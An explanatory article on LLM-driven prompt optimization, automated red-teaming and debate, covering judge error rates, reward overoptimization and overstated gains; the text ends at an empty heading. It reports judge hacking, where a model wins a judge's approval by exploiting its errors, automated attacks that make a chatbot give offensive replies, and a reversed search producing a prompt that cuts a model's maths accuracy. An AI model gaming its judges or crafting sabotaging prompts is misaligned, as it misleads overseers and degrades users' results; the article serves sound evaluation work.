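# Language models that improve prompts, attack models and debate: how the loops work and how far to trust safety evaluations built on them

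## The three loops and the parts they share

A large language model is a program that continues text. A developer or user steers its output with a prompt, which is the text it continues. Developers used to write prompts and test models by hand. They now give much of that work to language models, which rewrite prompts, write questions meant to make another model misbehave (red-teaming), and argue opposite sides of a question before a judge (debate). Each of these runs as a loop in which a model proposes text, something scores the text, and the score shapes the next proposal, so a safety evaluation built on the loop can be no better than the scoring.

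Debate is the oldest of the three loops. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems whose answers they cannot check unaided. In February 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues) used the language model Gopher to write test questions for a chatbot that also ran on Gopher. Automatic prompt engineering got its name and present form that November from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues), which used a single language model for the whole prompt search. Earlier work had split that search among specialised models and human templates.

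The generator is the model that writes the candidates. The target is the model whose behaviour someone wants to improve or test. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier (a model that assigns labels) or another language model, scores each output. A selection rule then determines which candidates are kept and which are given to the generator as examples for its next batch. One model can fill several of these roles.

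| | Prompt improvement | Red-teaming | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator writes | instructions | test questions | arguments |
| Target | the model that follows the instructions | the chatbot under test | the debaters themselves, when verdicts train them |
| Judge | often a plain comparison with known answers | a classifier, language model or person | a person or language model |
| Score | share of examples answered correctly | whether the reply counts as a failure | which side won |
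| Selection rule | keep the best instructions | keep the questions that caused failures | accept the winner's answer, or reward the winner in training |

Selection rules tend to be crude. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reviews systems that rewrite their own prompts, code or weights and finds that they accept a rewrite either when the model judges it useful or when a single aggregate number goes up.

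### One cycle of each

Suppose a software company wants a model to sort support tickets into billing, technical and account problems, and has 250 tickets that staff have labelled. It reserves 200. The generator receives five of the remaining 50 with their labels and writes ten candidate instructions. One is simply to pick a category. A longer one adds that a ticket mentioning a charge belongs under billing even if a bug caused the charge. The target sorts the 50 tickets under each instruction, getting 38 right with the simple one and 43 with the longer one. The selection rule keeps the two best instructions, and the generator writes variants of them for the next cycle. When the company is satisfied, it runs the winner once on the 200 reserved tickets.

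Zhou and colleagues' method has the same outline. It scores candidates on random subsets of the examples, scores the promising ones further, and can then generate new instructions similar to the ones it keeps. They also tried scoring candidates by the probability the target assigned to the right answer, instead of counting right answers, because they hoped this would better distinguish between candidates when all of them are poor.

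In red-teaming, a generator might write questions to test whether a travel company's chatbot will insult anyone. Prompted to list questions a customer might ask, it produces "What time is breakfast?" and "Which country sends the worst tourists?", among others. The chatbot answers both. A classifier gives the breakfast reply a 1% chance of being offensive and the tourist reply 90%, so the tourist question is added to the generator's next prompt as an example to imitate. Perez and colleagues ran one of their methods this way, and questions that had drawn more offensive replies were more likely to be chosen as examples. A rising score here means the generator is getting better at making the chatbot fail.

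The debate example is a disputed sum. Eight invoices are for 31, 47, 52, 18, 64, 29, 75 and 40, which add up to 356. Debater A claims the total is 366, debater B claims it is 356, and the judge doesn't have time to add them all. A has to split the claim into halves, and gives 148 for the first four invoices and 218 for the last four. B disputes the 218. A splits it into 93 and 125, and B disputes the 125. A splits that into 75 and 50, and B disputes the 50. The judge opens the last invoice, sees that it is for 40, and rules for B, having checked three additions and one invoice. With 1,024 invoices, the same procedure would take ten splits. If A had told the truth from the start, B could have disputed only correct figures and would have lost.

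This example is adapted from Irving and colleagues, whose debaters dispute how many prime numbers lie below a very large number until the judge settles the matter by testing one number. In their game, both debaters receive a question, state their answers and take turns making statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A single debate selects an answer and stops, but it becomes a loop when developers train the debaters on the verdicts, as the 2018 proposal intended. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Invoices suit the claim unusually well because every false total contains a false part that anyone can look up.

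### How far a loop turns back on itself

People use "self-improvement" for all of this and for a good deal more. It helps to ask what the model is changing.

In the ticket example, a model edits the prompt that steers the target model. The target's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change, and anyone can read the new prompt or restore the old one. Editing prompts this way is routine. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes improvement against a fixed outside evaluator as "already industrial practice".

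A model can also edit its own editing instructions. If the generator starts from the instruction "write a clearer version of this prompt", the loop can revise that instruction as well. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. Good evidence that the editor has improved is rare. A better final prompt is not enough, because an unchanged editor may also produce better results when it starts from a better prompt. The clean test gives the old and new editors the same starting prompt and the same budget, then compares their results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure and 4 ran that test. In one of the 4, the updated procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The census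 covers only papers that use the label, so its proportions are weak evidence about practice at large, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

Developers can also change the target's weights by training it on a loop's winning answers, successful attacks or judge's verdicts. When a language-model judge supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In their survey, Chen and colleagues count 340 papers on models that train on their own data, rewards or teaching signals, and call this "the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard". The count comes from a sample of papers that were classified approximately, and it covers the large laboratories' work only where they have published it.

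A system that designs its successor would take over choices that people still make in the loops above, such as what to work on and what counts as better. The AI developer Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for this case. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added "We are not there yet". *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an October paper from the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system designs its own successors or sets its own research agenda. Some other companies use the term more loosely, for any AI feedback on model improvement, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The same article gives Anthropic's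 figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

### Examples, judges and their errors

The 50 tickets that the company used to compare instructions are its development set, and the 200 that it kept out of the search are its held-out set. The 200 tickets stay held out only as long as the company doesn't use them to choose an instruction. If it tries three finalists on them and ships the best, the winner's score on those tickets is no longer an unbiased measure of its performance.

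Researchers often fail to keep development and evaluation tasks separate. In the census by Chen and colleagues, 81 of the 90 studies reported some evaluation that might go beyond the development tasks, but only 54 used tasks that had played no part in any selection. Another 14 used their evaluation tasks to choose something, such as which saved version of a model to report. The count of 54 is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and in the random sample that people also classified, 45% of studies used tasks not used for selection, compared with 60% overall.

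A string comparison can score the output for a ticket because the ticket has a label, but an insult or a persuasive argument needs a judge. The survey by Chen and colleagues uses "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as a program that checks formal proofs, and "judge" for trained or prompted evaluators without one. A language-model judge reads the output, often alongside a list of criteria, and returns a verdict or a grade. Such judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for their own. The survey finds that loops show stronger improvement the closer their signal is to formal verification, and the weakest improvement when a model assesses itself.

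Two rates describe a judge's errors on a yes-or-no question. Measuring them takes a set of outputs whose true status is already known, usually because people have labelled them with care. Say a judge reads 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 100 are in fact harmful:

| | Judge flags the reply | Judge passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless (900) | 45 | 855 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even with these rates, a third of the 135 flags are wrong, because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones. The same errors distort the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial goals that the judge counts as achieved.

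If a classifier produces many false positives, Perez and colleagues advise treating the outputs it flags as possible failures for a person or another classifier to confirm. They consider missed failures worse than false positives because nobody looks for them. Lowering the threshold for flagging an output catches more failures but also produces more false positives.

These rates were also measured on a particular set of replies, and they may not hold in a red-teaming loop, which does not sample replies at random. If one phrasing produces harmless replies that the judge always flags, the selection rule keeps that phrasing and the generator writes more like it. The false positive rate within the loop's output can then climb far above 5%.

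### Why searching harder can widen the gap

The company wants next month's tickets sorted correctly, but its loop counts correct labels on 50 old ones. Debate is meant to find the truth, but it is scored by which debater the judge believed. Perez and colleagues wanted test questions that were both varied and difficult. They trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier judged a reply offensive. In the strongest setting, its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one kind of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

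Luck alone will raise a loop's score without bringing it closer to its aim. Chen and colleagues calculate what a loop would show if it achieved nothing. The loop scores a starting prompt and N rewrites, none of them truly better, and accepts a rewrite whenever its score beats the best so far. If the scoring errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the i-th prompt scored sets a new record with probability 1/i. The expected number of accepted "improvements" is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N+1), which is 2.9 for 25 rewrites and 6.5 for 1,000. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, 99 useless rewrites produce an expected gain of 2.51σ on the development set and zero on a clean held-out set.

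In the ticket example, σ is about 5.7 points for a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% scored on 50 tickets, so the illusory gain would be around 14 points. The real gain should be smaller, because all the prompts are scored on the same 50 tickets and their errors are correlated, but it still grows with the number of prompts tried.

Well-behaved noise of this sort makes a gain look bigger than it is, but it does not make the product worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put this precisely. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then the share of a candidate's lead that one should expect to be real is

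Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

Where the two vary equally, half the lead is real. More search still helps on average, only by less than the score indicates.

Their experiment found something worse. They worked with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A fixed model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human opinion, and its preferences served to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised answers against a proxy, in one version by sampling n answers and keeping the one it rated highest, and watched the score from the large model. That score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection it followed

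R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy: α sets the initial gain and β how quickly the losses catch up. True quality peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond that point the proxy's rating goes on rising while the answers get worse, and at d = α/β the whole gain has gone. The three authors fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave better true scores.

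The "true" score came from another model, so the experiment establishes the shape of the curve but not where the peak would be if people did the scoring. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime where a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward. It notes that a 2024 study saw the same rise and fall in training without a separate reward model.

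A language-model judge is also a proxy. The census by Chen and colleagues describes a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs, while their accuracy on a hidden exact-match test stayed flat. This is judge hacking, in which a model learns to win a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. Judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

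A held-out set does not correct for the judge's bias if the same judge scores it. In one analysis of the problem, the gain measured on new examples is off by λ times the growth in the judge's bias during the search. The factor λ is 1 when the final grader is the same judge used in the same way, and 0 when the grader's errors are unrelated to that bias. Switching to another company's model does not guarantee a low λ, as the self-play case shows. To estimate λ, an evaluator needs a reference with unrelated errors: a program that checks the claimed property, a panel of experts with a measured level of agreement, or a fixed set of labelled answers.

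## How to improve a prompt with a language model

The support-ticket loop is the simplest form of prompt search, and the published methods use the same cycle. They differ mainly in what input the generator gets and which earlier prompts it revises.

### The procedure

1. Fix the task and the metric: what the target receives, what counts as a correct output, and which program or judge decides.
2. Collect examples with known answers. Set some aside as the held-out set and use the rest as the development set.
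3. Score the starting prompt on the development set and write the result down.
4. Have the generator propose new prompts.
5. Run the target with each new prompt and score the outputs. Trying a prompt on a few examples first, and running only the promising ones on the full set, saves calls.
6. Select the prompts that stay in play and the ones that the generator will revise next.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the budget runs out or new rounds stop helping. Then run the starting prompt and the winner on the held-out set.

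The metric should be chosen carefully because the search will improve whatever the metric rewards, including formatting. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) tested GEPA, a search method described below, on a DeepSeek model and the maths benchmark MATH-500. The share of held-out answers that exactly matched the answer key rose from 85.2% to 90.8% (p = 0.0047), while a hand-written prompt produced a statistically insignificant gain of 2 points. The winning prompt included instructions to output only the final answer and follow the key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals, which turned near-misses into matches. That gain is useful to a company that feeds the answers to another program, but it is weak evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

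Step 3 is easy to forget. *U4RASD at KnowledgeGraphEval-2026* (2026) used GEPA to revise a prompt for extracting relations from Arabic text, and the best prompt reached 54% accuracy on 196 development examples. The paper claimed no improvement because nobody had recorded the starting prompt's score on those examples.

There is no reliable sign that a search has finished, so the number of rounds is best set in advance according to the available budget. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) ran 45 searches of 20 rounds each. Some found their final prompt in round 1 and some in round 19, and in several no rewrite beat the starting prompt.

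### What the generator gets to read

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a 2022 method by Zhou and colleagues, gives a generator a few inputs with their correct outputs, and the generator proposes instructions that might produce those outputs. It then writes variants of the best instructions. Because it receives no information about the errors those instructions led to, the variants are little more than rewordings, and APE's quality levelled off after about three rounds.

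OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) shows the generator earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. In 2023 it produced the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". With that prompt, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 77.9% with a prompt from APE.

A score ranks prompts but doesn't explain the ranking. ProTeGi, also from 2023, adds written criticism. A model reads the examples that the prompt got wrong, describes the prompt's fault, and edits the prompt to correct it. If the target files "the app crashed and charged me again" under technical problems, the criticism might be that the prompt doesn't cover bugs that cost the customer money. This criticism takes the place of the gradient that developers calculate when they train a model's weights. A gradient gives the direction in which to change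 each number to reduce the error, and nobody can calculate one for a sentence in the same way. ProTeGi also revises several of the top-scoring prompts in parallel, a procedure called beam search.

TextGrad passes a language model's criticism back through systems with several components. Suppose a system uses one prompt to write a search query, a second to summarise the retrieved documents, and a third to answer the question. If the answer is wrong because the summary left out a date, the criticism of the answer leads to a criticism of the summary, which TextGrad can use to revise the summarising prompt.

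Each step in a system like this one has a prompt, which can contain both an instruction and demonstrations, which are worked examples for the target to imitate. The programming framework DSPy generates demonstrations for each step automatically. MIPRO chooses instructions and demonstrations together. With ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each of three steps, there are a million combinations, too many to score them all. MIPRO therefore uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the combinations already scored and uses it to pick the next ones to try.

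### Promptbreeder: evolving the instructions that do the rewriting

Unlike the methods above, Promptbreeder also evolves the instruction that tells the generator how to rewrite a prompt. Fernando and colleagues call this instruction a mutation-prompt, M, and call the prompt it rewrites a task-prompt, P. The generator makes a new task-prompt by continuing the two texts joined together, P′ = LLM(M + P). It makes a new mutation-prompt in the same way, M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is a "hyper-mutation" prompt that stays fixed.

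Promptbreeder evolves bundles, each containing two task-prompts, which the target applies one after the other, and their mutation-prompt. If the final prompt will include worked examples, the bundle also holds a set of correct workings. The generator writes each task-prompt in the first population from a description of the problem, a randomly drawn mutation-prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and a randomly drawn "thinking style" such as "Let's think step by step".

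The system selects units by tournament. It draws two units, scores each on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Fernando and colleagues ran populations of 50 units for 20 to 30 generations, and each unit competed against one other in every generation. If the system scores each unit once per generation, with two task-prompts per question, a run takes 200,000 to 300,000 calls to the target model.

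For each mutation the system picks one of nine operators at random, with equal probability. They fall into five classes:

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Direct | The generator writes a task-prompt from the problem description alone, or rewrites the parent as its mutation-prompt instructs |
| Estimation of distribution | The generator continues a list of task-prompts, drawn either from the current population or from past winners |
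| Hypermutation | The generator writes a new mutation-prompt, which then rewrites the task-prompt |
| Lamarckian | The generator reads a working that reached the right answer and guesses the instruction behind it |
| Crossover and shuffling | The system swaps in a task-prompt from another unit, or replaces some of the worked examples |

One of the list operators orders the task-prompts from worst to best but falsely tells the generator that they run from best to worst, because with a truthful label the generator stayed too close to the last entry. In early trials, the generator also made no use of numerical scores and copied existing entries instead, which is in tension with OPRO's approach of supplying scores. Both observations concern models from 2023.

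Promptbreeder's best GSM8K prompt without worked examples scored 83.9% with PaLM 2-L, compared with 80.2% for OPRO and 60.5% for Plan-and-Solve+, a hand-designed strategy. The prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, an evolved pair of long prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for the prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech".

Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential parts one at a time to find out what each contributes. Each run used a population of 10 and made 200 evaluations. Replacing hypermutation with ordinary rewriting made results worse on most datasets, but removing the varied rewordings that fill the first population, before any mutation-prompt has evolved, hurt results most.

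A second ablation used ETHOS with a deliberately vague description, "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%. Without the Lamarckian operator it scored 64.6%, presumably because the description was so vague that only the correct workings showed what the task was. In another run, Fernando and colleagues switched off hypermutation (which evolves the mutation-prompts), the varied mutation-prompts and the varied initial task-prompts together, and the system scored 68.7%. Restoring hypermutation raised the score to 70.4%, and restoring the varied mutation-prompts as well raised it to 73.7%. Hypermutation therefore recovered 1.7 of the 12.9 points lost, though the amount might differ if the parts were restored in another order.

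Some evidence suggests that rewriting the mutation-prompts helps the search, but most of the benefit came from variety at the start and from learning from correct answers. The ablations don't cleanly test whether the evolved mutation-prompts are better at editing than the original ones, because they never compare the two from the same starting point.

### GEPA: full traces and a Pareto front

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives the generator much more to read. The method, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, records each run's execution trace: the prompts, the target's reasoning, and any tool calls with their results. It adds any text the scorer produced while computing the score, such as a compiler's error message. The generator reads all this and rewrites one prompt. If a system has several prompts, GEPA rewrites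 them in turn.

GEPA splits the development set into feedback examples, which the generator learns from, and Pareto examples, which GEPA uses only to score prompts when choosing which one to revise next.

Here is one update for the ticket sorter, with invented scores on three Pareto tickets. The starting prompt says only to pick a category. Prompt A adds that any ticket mentioning a charge belongs under billing. Prompt B adds that login trouble belongs under account and any other problem belongs under technical, so it misfiles double charges.

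| | "You charged my card twice" | "The app crashed and charged me again" | "I can't log in with my new email" | Average | Chance of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2/3 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1/3 |

A search that used average scores would revise A and drop B, whose average is no better than the starting prompt's. GEPA instead compares the prompts' scores on each ticket. A ties with the starting prompt for the best score on the first ticket and has the best score alone on the second, while B has the best score alone on the third. GEPA drops the starting prompt because A does at least as well on every ticket and better on one. A and B form the Pareto front. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from this front at random, weighted by the number of tickets on which each prompt has the best score.

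Suppose the search draws B. The target runs B on three feedback tickets, gets one right and files two refund requests under technical. For each mistake, the scorer returns a 0 and a note saying that the customer wants money back, so the correct answer is billing. The generator reads B, the tickets, the target's reasoning and the notes, then writes prompt C, which keeps B's login rule and sends anything about money to billing. C gets all three feedback tickets right. Because C beat B on those tickets, the target also runs it on the Pareto tickets, where it scores 1 on each. If the search had kept only A, the generator would have had to discover the login rule again.

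When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the Pareto examples, so the front affects only which prompts it revises. A prompt can join the front through one lucky answer, but the weighting limits how much of the budget such prompts use.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The mean score rose from 48.8 to 54.9 when they always revised the prompt with the best average, to 54.0 with beam search, and to 61.3 with the Pareto front.

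Their best-known result is a comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. They measured cost in rollouts. One rollout is one run of the whole system on one example, including the scoring, and can involve several model calls. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task. The scores below are percentages on test examples, again with Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
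|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
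| Mean | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five tasks and 6 points lower on AIME. The abstract's "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. By the full budgets in the table, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts.

GRPO barely improved results on HotpotQA and worsened them on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues note that projects using GRPO often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their comparison is therefore good evidence for using GEPA when rollouts are scarce, but it doesn't show how the two would compare if GRPO had more rollouts.

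With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target, GEPA raised the mean over the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad reached 59.1 and MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, reached 58.7. Prompts that GEPA had evolved on Qwen3 8B scored 62.0 when Agrawal and colleagues moved them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. An optional step that merges prompts from separate lines of descent raised the mean by about a point on GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by 2.5 points on Qwen3 8B, where the IFBench score fell below that of the starting prompt.

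GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidates on the Pareto examples. The generator needed traces from only 79 to 737 rollouts to reach the best prompts. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tests variants of GEPA that put less effort into scoring prompts and more into proposing them. The variants revise several prompts at once and score 20 candidates in full instead of 30. Between them, they came first on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, but as a group they had more chances to come first than GEPA alone.

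The same search can also find prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and required the prompt to keep the task intact. The search produced an instruction padded with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

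### Which evidence to show the generator

GEPA's generator reads whatever the sampled examples produce, successes and failures alike. An earlier method, StraGo, was built on the observation that a revision based only on failures can break cases the prompt already handled. Zhou and Cheng tested this and related choices. They ran nine strategies on five datasets, using a search modelled on GEPA, with Qwen3.5-9B as both generator and target. The gains below are over the starting prompt, in percentage points on test examples:

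| What the generator reads | Mean gain, five datasets | Mean gain without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| A balance of failures and successes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Examples in every second round | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| No examples, but every new prompt must beat its parent on three | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Examples as they come | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| No examples and no such check | 1.4 | 0.0 |

The strategy that uses only failures looks best across the five datasets because of LiveBench-Math, where its score rose from 34% to 68%. The starting prompt there was just "Answer the given math question" with a fixed reminder about format, which left plenty of room for improvement. The strategies rank differently on the other four datasets. Zhou and Cheng ran only one search per strategy and dataset, and the strategies used different numbers of model calls, so a difference of a point or two is too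 small to show which strategy is better.

Revising a prompt using only its failures broke fewer working cases than using a balanced mix in mathematics, but more in science. On LiveBench-Math, the failures-only prompt lost 7.5% of the questions that the starting prompt had answered correctly, while the balanced prompt lost 25%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the losses were 19.6% for failures only and 16.5% for the balanced mix. All eight strategies that changed the GPQA prompt overfitted, raising its score on the development set but lowering it on the held-out test set.

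A quick check on three examples is the most dependable of these choices. In two of the strategies, the generator wrote its prompts without seeing any examples. One of them required a new prompt to beat its parent on three examples before the search scored it in full, and it did better than the other by 3.1 points on average. The check also changed how the search chose among the prompts, so it doesn't account for the whole difference. The mean gain was 2.2 points when a language model picked the most promising prompt and 3.6 when the search picked by measured score.

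Telling the generator to write facts and formulas from the examples into the prompt, rather than forbidding it, raised the score on HotpotQA by 6.2 points and lowered it on OlympiadBench, another maths set, by 2.2. A reasonable default is to show mostly failures with some successes, keep the three-example check, and try the alternatives if the task justifies the effort.

### How many examples, and which

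A larger development set makes each score more reliable, but it can also leave the search with nothing to work on. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why by splitting the variation in prompt scores into two parts. Take N prompts and one question, and let the target answer the question M times under each prompt. If pₙ is the probability of a correct answer under prompt n, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, the expected variance of the N measured scores is

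(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + 1/N · Σ (pₙ − p̄)².

The first term is luck in the target's answers, and it shrinks as M grows. The second is the real difference between the prompts, which is the only part a search can use. Adding questions also averages out the luck, but if one prompt helps with geometry and another with algebra, it averages out the real differences too, and all the prompts end up with similar scores.

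Gao and colleagues found this pattern on AIME. They used reinforcement learning to train a generator that writes prompts for Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights stayed fixed. Training on all 30 questions from AIME 2024 did not help. They then looked for the pair of questions whose results varied most from prompt to prompt. Training on one such pair raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026.

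Training on a second highly ranked pair gave 50.1% on AIME 2025, and training on single questions gave 47.8% and 45.0%. With Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller target model, the best pair added only 1.4 points. The main reported gain thus comes from the best of several subsets, and choosing among subsets requires many answers per question to separate real differences from luck.

On IFBench, by contrast, training on more questions worked better, because a prompt that helps a model obey one exact instruction tends to help it obey others. Training on all 64 questions raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, while training on 16 raised it to 37.4% and training on 4 raised it to 35.7%.

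GEPA scored 39.1% on IFBench, matching the full-set result, but gained nothing on AIME, even when Gao and colleagues gave it the successful pair. Its AIME prompt contained advice about particular geometry problems from the training set. Agrawal and colleagues had reported AIME gains of 4.7 points on Qwen3 8B and 10 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, so a gain on one model is poor evidence that another will benefit.

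Before running a search, you can check whether it is worthwhile by writing five very different prompts by hand and running each several times on the same examples. If results vary as much between runs of one prompt as between the five prompts, a search will mostly select prompts that did well by chance. More runs per example may help. If the examples vary a lot, splitting them into groups and writing a prompt for each may also help.

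### Whether to keep a memory of past edits

Most prompt searches start from scratch on each task and keep only the final prompt. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Liang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) describes MemAPO, which keeps two stores of experience. One holds templates, each with a strategy that worked, the conditions in which it applies and the cases it solved. The other holds general rules about recurring mistakes.

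MemAPO finds the templates whose conditions most closely resemble the question and adds them to the prompt, along with all the rules about mistakes. During training, it checks the target's answer against the known one. If the answer is wrong, the target writes a reflection and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The model then adds, revises, deletes or keeps templates. After training, the system still retrieves from memory but answers only once.

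Liang and colleagues compared six methods on six tasks with two target models. MemAPO had the best average score on both models and cost about 57% less than TextGrad. The methods also differ in how they retry and reflect, so MemAPO's memory may not account for all of its advantage.

Memory also makes the prompt harder to review. With APE or GEPA, a person can read the final prompt before anyone uses it. MemAPO assembles a different prompt for each question, so a reviewer also has to check the stored templates and the retrieval rule. MemAPO does have a safeguard that would be useful in any prompt search. Before accepting a revised template, it tests the new strategy on a sample of the cases the old one solved and rejects the revision if any of them now fails.

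## How to check that the new prompt is better

### Why the winning score is too high

As in the ticket example, picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's accuracy. Suppose a search scores 50 prompts on 100 examples each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winner scores about 80%.

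Real searches usually score every prompt on the same examples, which shrinks the effect. If the 100 examples happen to be easy, all 50 scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Only examples that some prompts get right and others get wrong affect the ranking. When the prompts are equally accurate, the standard error relevant to the choice is √(d/2n), where n is the number of examples and d is the share of them that one prompt in a typical pair gets right and the other gets wrong. If the prompts' errors were independent, d would be 42%. The winner appears to score about 77% if d is 20%, and about 75% if d is 10%.

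On a held-out set the winner's expected score is the true 70%, because those examples played no part in the choice.

When the prompts differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) estimate that share with the ratio given earlier for noisy scores, variance in quality divided by total variance. They count as noise only the error that the candidates don't share. They tested the estimate on runs where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. With 16 examples per score, the best rewrite's true lead over its batch's average was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across all the set sizes they tried, the estimated share was off by about 6 percentage points on average.

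Trying one rewrite at a time can still select prompts that scored well by luck. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites in these runs improved on the prompt they revised. A loop that keeps any rewrite with a better score therefore tests many bad rewrites and keeps the lucky ones. If a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by one standard error, the loop accepts it only when chance raises its score by more than that. On average, the accepted rewrites score 1.53 standard errors above their true accuracy.

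Hu and Tang then fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran eight searches in each of four combinations of model and task. When the loop selected prompts on 16 examples, its final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out examples by 13 to 20 points. With 256 examples the excess was 1 to 5 points. They found the same bias in GEPA's validation scores, the ones it uses to choose which prompt to return. The table shows average gains in percentage points with 16 validation examples and Qwen3.5-4B as the target:

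| Starting point | Task | Gain on the 16 examples | Gain on 600 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Original prompt | Banking77 (classifying bank queries) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Original prompt | GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA's own best prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA's own best prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

This bias affects anyone who judges progress by the optimizer's log, but not GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test examples.

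A larger development set gives more accurate scores but uses up more of the search budget. When Hu and Tang let GEPA score 2,250 outputs on TREC, it built a pool of 91 prompts with a development set of 16 examples, but only 9 prompts with a set of 256. The held-out gains were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. A small development set can therefore be a sensible choice if nobody treats its scores as results. Requiring a statistically significant improvement before accepting each change reduced the held-out gain on TREC by 7 and 12 points, because the loop also rejected good rewrites.

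### A held-out score with an interval

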